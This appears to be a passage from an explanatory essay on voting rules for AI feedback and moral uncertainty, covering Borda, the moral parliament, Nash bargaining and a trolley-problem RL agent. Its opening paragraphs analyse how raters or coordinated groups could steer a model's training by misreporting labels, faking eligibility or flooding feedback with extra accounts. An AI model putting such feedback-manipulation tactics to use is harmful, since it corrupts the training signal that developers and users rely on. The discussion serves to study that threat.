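To steer a model by misreporting, a rater needs a preference about the model's behaviour, some knowledge of how the developer combines the labels, and enough labels to affect the result. A paid rater usually has little of any of these. Raters have stronger reasons to work quickly, agree with whatever standard the employer checks, and qualify for better-paid tasks. Hao and Duan cite evidence that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim the demographic background or experience that a task requires. If a scheme weights annotators by background, a rater who falsely claims to belong to an underrepresented group adds weight to that group's total without sharing its views, even if every label is honest.

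Organised groups, such as political campaigns or companies, are different because they may care a great deal about what a chatbot says and can coordinate their members' feedback. An and Du include users and red-teamers, who test a model by trying to make it misbehave, among those who may want to steer it. Developers also have less control over users than over contractors. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most research on annotators' incentives assumes contracted professionals, and proposes a way to filter and weight feedback from unvetted users.

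None of these studies measures how often annotators lie to steer a model, so the theorems show only that they could gain by lying. Among paid raters, careless work and false claims about eligibility are probably more common. When feedback is open, flooding it with extra accounts is a more practical threat than a calculated lie, because it works even if the group knows nothing about the voting rule. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent flooding, since the group can report its true preferences from every account.

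## Can moral theories be given votes in proportion to their credibility?

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a problem similar to a divided council's, because the theories rank the options differently and the person can choose only one option. Some philosophers propose treating each theory as a voter, weighted by the person's credence in it (how likely they think it is to be true). This avoids two problems that arise with annotators, who can misreport their rankings or open extra accounts.

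No voting rule would be needed if every theory measured the options on a common scale. A person could multiply each theory's value for an option by their credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call this maximising expected choiceworthiness and defend using it whenever it can be applied. It resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, with credences as the weights.

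But some theories only rank actions. In Kant's ethics, as MacAskill and his co-authors read it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of these differences is larger. Other theories do measure such differences, but not in a common unit. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and neither theory provides a way to compare how much is at stake under each.

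MacAskill concedes in an interview, *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, that many philosophers reject the whole project because they deny that what a person ought to do depends on their moral uncertainty. An obvious difficulty with their view is that someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true can't simply follow it.

### Borda or the most credible theory?

MacAskill argued in 2016 that a weighted Borda count works even when theories provide only rankings. One example in the book is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him.

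| Theory | Credence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | convict | retrial | acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | retrial | acquit | convict |
| Deontological | 31% | acquit | retrial | convict |

If the judge follows the most credible theory, she convicts, although she has 65% credence in theories that rank convicting last. The Borda rule selects a retrial, with 134 points to 96 for acquitting and 70 for convicting. Divided by 100, these scores are the expected number of options that the true theory ranks lower. Since only one of the theories can be true, this expectation weights each theory by its probability, not by the log-odds that suit independent experts.

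Suppose instead that three theories have the rankings and weights from the original example: x > y > z with 40% credence, y > z > x with 35%, and z > x > y with 25%. Following the most credible theory gives x, while Borda gives y, as it did for the groups.

This result is awkward for MacAskill and his co-authors. They discuss a manager whose theories rank three job applicants in the same kind of cycle, with credences of 40, 30 and 30%. They argue that the ranking with the highest credence should win, since each applicant appears once in every position. Borda gives the same result in that case, but only because the theory that ranks the leading theory's second choice first has less than a third of the credence. If that theory had 35% and the leading theory still had 40%, Borda would choose the leading theory's second choice, which violates the principle that was supposed to support Borda.

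The Simpson-Kramer method, a rule based on pairwise majorities, selects x instead because it chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Option x loses to z by 20 points of credence, y loses to x by 30, and z loses to y by 50. MacAskill and his co-authors reject this method, along with every other rule that always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists, because such rules can give perverse results when new evidence changes credences. In their example, a military commander chooses among four plans, then hears arguments that raise her credence in the last theory.

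| Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |
| **Simpson-Kramer winner** | **D** | **B** |
| **Borda winner** | **A** | **D** |

Under Simpson-Kramer, the new evidence for the last theory changes the winner from D to B, which that theory ranks lower. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists has this flaw for some set of rankings. Under Borda, the same evidence changes the winner from the theory's last choice to its second.

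A weakness of Borda is that it ties all three options when two theories with 50% credence each rank them in opposite orders, although the middle option might seem a sensible compromise. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that choosing the middle option for its safety would be risk-averse, and that they assume risk neutrality when options do have measurable value under the theories.

### Rankings without strengths

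The Borda rule awards points for rank, so it treats the difference between murder and lying as equal to the difference between lying and failing to help. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this seems to assign numerical values to theories that have none. Maskin's defence of Borda, that rankings contain evidence of how strong a voter's preferences are, doesn't help here, because a theory that only ranks options has no strengths of preference. A defender can say that the points measure only rank, but must then explain why every step in a ranking should count the same.

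The result also depends on how one divides up the options. Suppose x is a donation that the person can make by card or by bank transfer, and every theory ranks the two methods equally. If these count as two options, and a tie gives each option half a point, both versions of x score 155 and the other two options score 145 each, so x now beats y. As with near-duplicate responses in AI training, one could give similar options less weight, but it is hard to see which measure of similarity between actions would be neutral between moral theories.

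Tarsney's alternative returns to pairwise comparisons but uses a stronger kind of defeat, in which x defeats y only if x beats y and every option that beats x also beats y. He argues that this mostly avoids the objection about new evidence. But in the 40/35/25 example, z beats x without beating y, so x doesn't defeat y. The same holds for the other two comparisons, so the rule accepts all three options.

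### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) adds negotiation before the vote, developing an idea that Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. A person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates vote believing that the winner will be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes (proportional-chances voting).

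The imaginary lottery gives even a small delegation something to bargain with, since each vote it casts changes the odds. Because the option with the most votes actually wins, the person never acts on a very unlikely theory by bad luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't notice it.

Suppose the theories in the 40/35/25 example value their first, second and last choices at 2, 1 and 0, like the groups in the max-min example. Without a deal, the lottery is again worth 1.15, 0.95 and 0.90 on average to the three delegations. If there is a new option, w, worth 1.5 according to every theory, all the delegates do better by agreeing to vote for it. But each delegation can gain by breaking the agreement. For example, if the others vote for w, the 40 delegates who favour x can raise their average from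 1.5 to 1.7 by voting for x. If all three delegations vote for their own first choices, they are back at the original lottery.

Vote trading is also meant to protect what each theory treats as most important, because delegates can give way on minor matters in return for support on major ones. For this to work, the parliament has to consider several decisions together. Suppose it votes on three proposals one at a time:

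| Proposal | Value to A (40%) | Value to B (35%) | Value to C (25%) | Credence in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 75% |
| 2 | −3 | +1 | +1 | 60% |
| 3 | +1 | −3 | +1 | 65% |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Each proposal passes, although rejecting all three would be better according to every theory. This conclusion requires no comparison between theories. The Borda rule gives the same result, because with two options it is majority rule. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several methods that avoid comparing stakes between theories, including always following the most credible theory, can lead to sequences of choices that are worse according to every theory.

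Delegates who considered all three proposals together could agree to reject them. Newberry and Ord accept that avoiding the problem entirely would mean settling all of a lifetime's decisions in a single vote, which would offer little practical guidance. They also acknowledge that separate votes can produce Condorcet's cycle.

Another difficulty is predicting what imaginary delegates would agree on. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours pork pie, the meal she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence that vertebrates matter too, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% that all animals matter, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a rule that forbids only pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But a deal on linguine seems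 at least as likely, because 70 of the 100 delegates slightly prefer it to curry, and the ten who care about clams have little to offer them at a single dinner in return for choosing curry.

### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined negotiation with a calculation that John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It selects the option or lottery with the largest value of

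G₁^p₁ × G₂^p₂ × … × Gₙ^pₙ,

where p₁ is the credence in the first theory and G₁ is the gain according to that theory, compared with what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Measuring a theory's values in a different unit multiplies the result for every option by the same number, so the theories don't need a common unit. Dividing a theory into several identical versions doesn't matter either. By contrast, someone who always follows the most credible theory, and has 9% credence in each of ten versions of utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, has to act as an egoist.

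If failing to agree would give every theory its worst outcome, the formula selects w in the example above. Without w, it selects a lottery with chances of about 38% for x, 43% for y and 18% for z. The average values are then 1.2, 1.05 and 0.75, exactly in proportion to the credences. But theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Someone has to choose that outcome, and the choice can change what the formula selects.

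The formula's result also depends on whether one considers decisions together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters most.

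| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies the formula to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, with an average value of 0 according to both theories. If she applies it to them as a single decision, she chooses the second row, which is worth 9 according to both.

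Bargaining can also justify dividing money between causes in proportion to one's credences. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But if each extra dollar does equal good, the bargaining formula ranks a 60–40 split no higher than a gamble with a 60% chance of giving everything to the first cause and a 40% chance of giving everything to the second. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the gamble.

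In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness with each theory's values rescaled to have the same spread. The published version (2024) leaves the question open. The best argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism better than maximising expected value does, though not completely. Fanaticism is when a very unlikely theory determines a choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. For example, there are about 10¹⁹ insects, so even a tiny credence that they can suffer could determine all of a person's moral choices.

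### Trolley problems for an AI agent

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried out two voting schemes on a simulated agent. The agent moved around a small grid in which a runaway trolley was heading for X people. Ecoffet and Lehman assigned these values to the outcomes:

| World | Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
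| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| | Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | The two classic actions | as above | as above |
| | Harm a very large number of people | −300 | −10 |

In Nash voting, a sub-agent represents each theory. Every sub-agent gets an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the scheme multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. Through training, each sub-agent learns to vote in its theory's interest. Variance voting takes each action's value according to a theory, subtracts the average over the available actions, divides by the theory's typical spread of values, and weights the result by credence. Sub-agents can't vote tactically under this scheme.

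| World | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | The more credible theory decides, whatever X is | Diverts the trolley more readily as X rises |
| Double | Pushes the man or does nothing | Diverts the trolley if the credences are similar |
| Doomsday | The extra option makes no difference | The extra option often changes the choice to doing nothing |

Under Nash voting, the stakes didn't affect the outcome in the classic world because both sub-agents used all their votes on the only decision. When they faced two trolley problems in a row, without being told how many people the second would endanger, they sometimes saved votes for it. In the double world, Nash voting occasionally produced the compromise if the sub-agents had trained without being told which theory they would face.

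In the double world with five people on the track, variance voting on this single decision selects the compromise of diverting the trolley for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%. Borda voting never selects this compromise outright, because the two theories rank the actions in opposite orders. It selects the action preferred by the more credible theory, and all three actions tie when each theory has 50% credence.

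But variance voting violates independence. With five people on the track in the classic world and only two actions available, the agent follows whichever theory has more than half the credence. Adding the doomsday action widens the range of utilitarian values far more than the range of deontological ones, so after normalization the utilitarian difference between one victim and five is close to zero. The agent then needs about 89% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley, even though neither theory would ever choose doomsday.

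Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one scheme over the other. Training under Nash voting was often unstable, and both schemes relied on values they had written by hand for a few simple outcomes. An agent in a realistic setting would first have to recognise harms, lies and broken promises before any theory could rank its actions.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. If most respondents have never thought about the question, the average of their answers is a poor guide to which theory is true, although it may be a fair way to share control among people who disagree.
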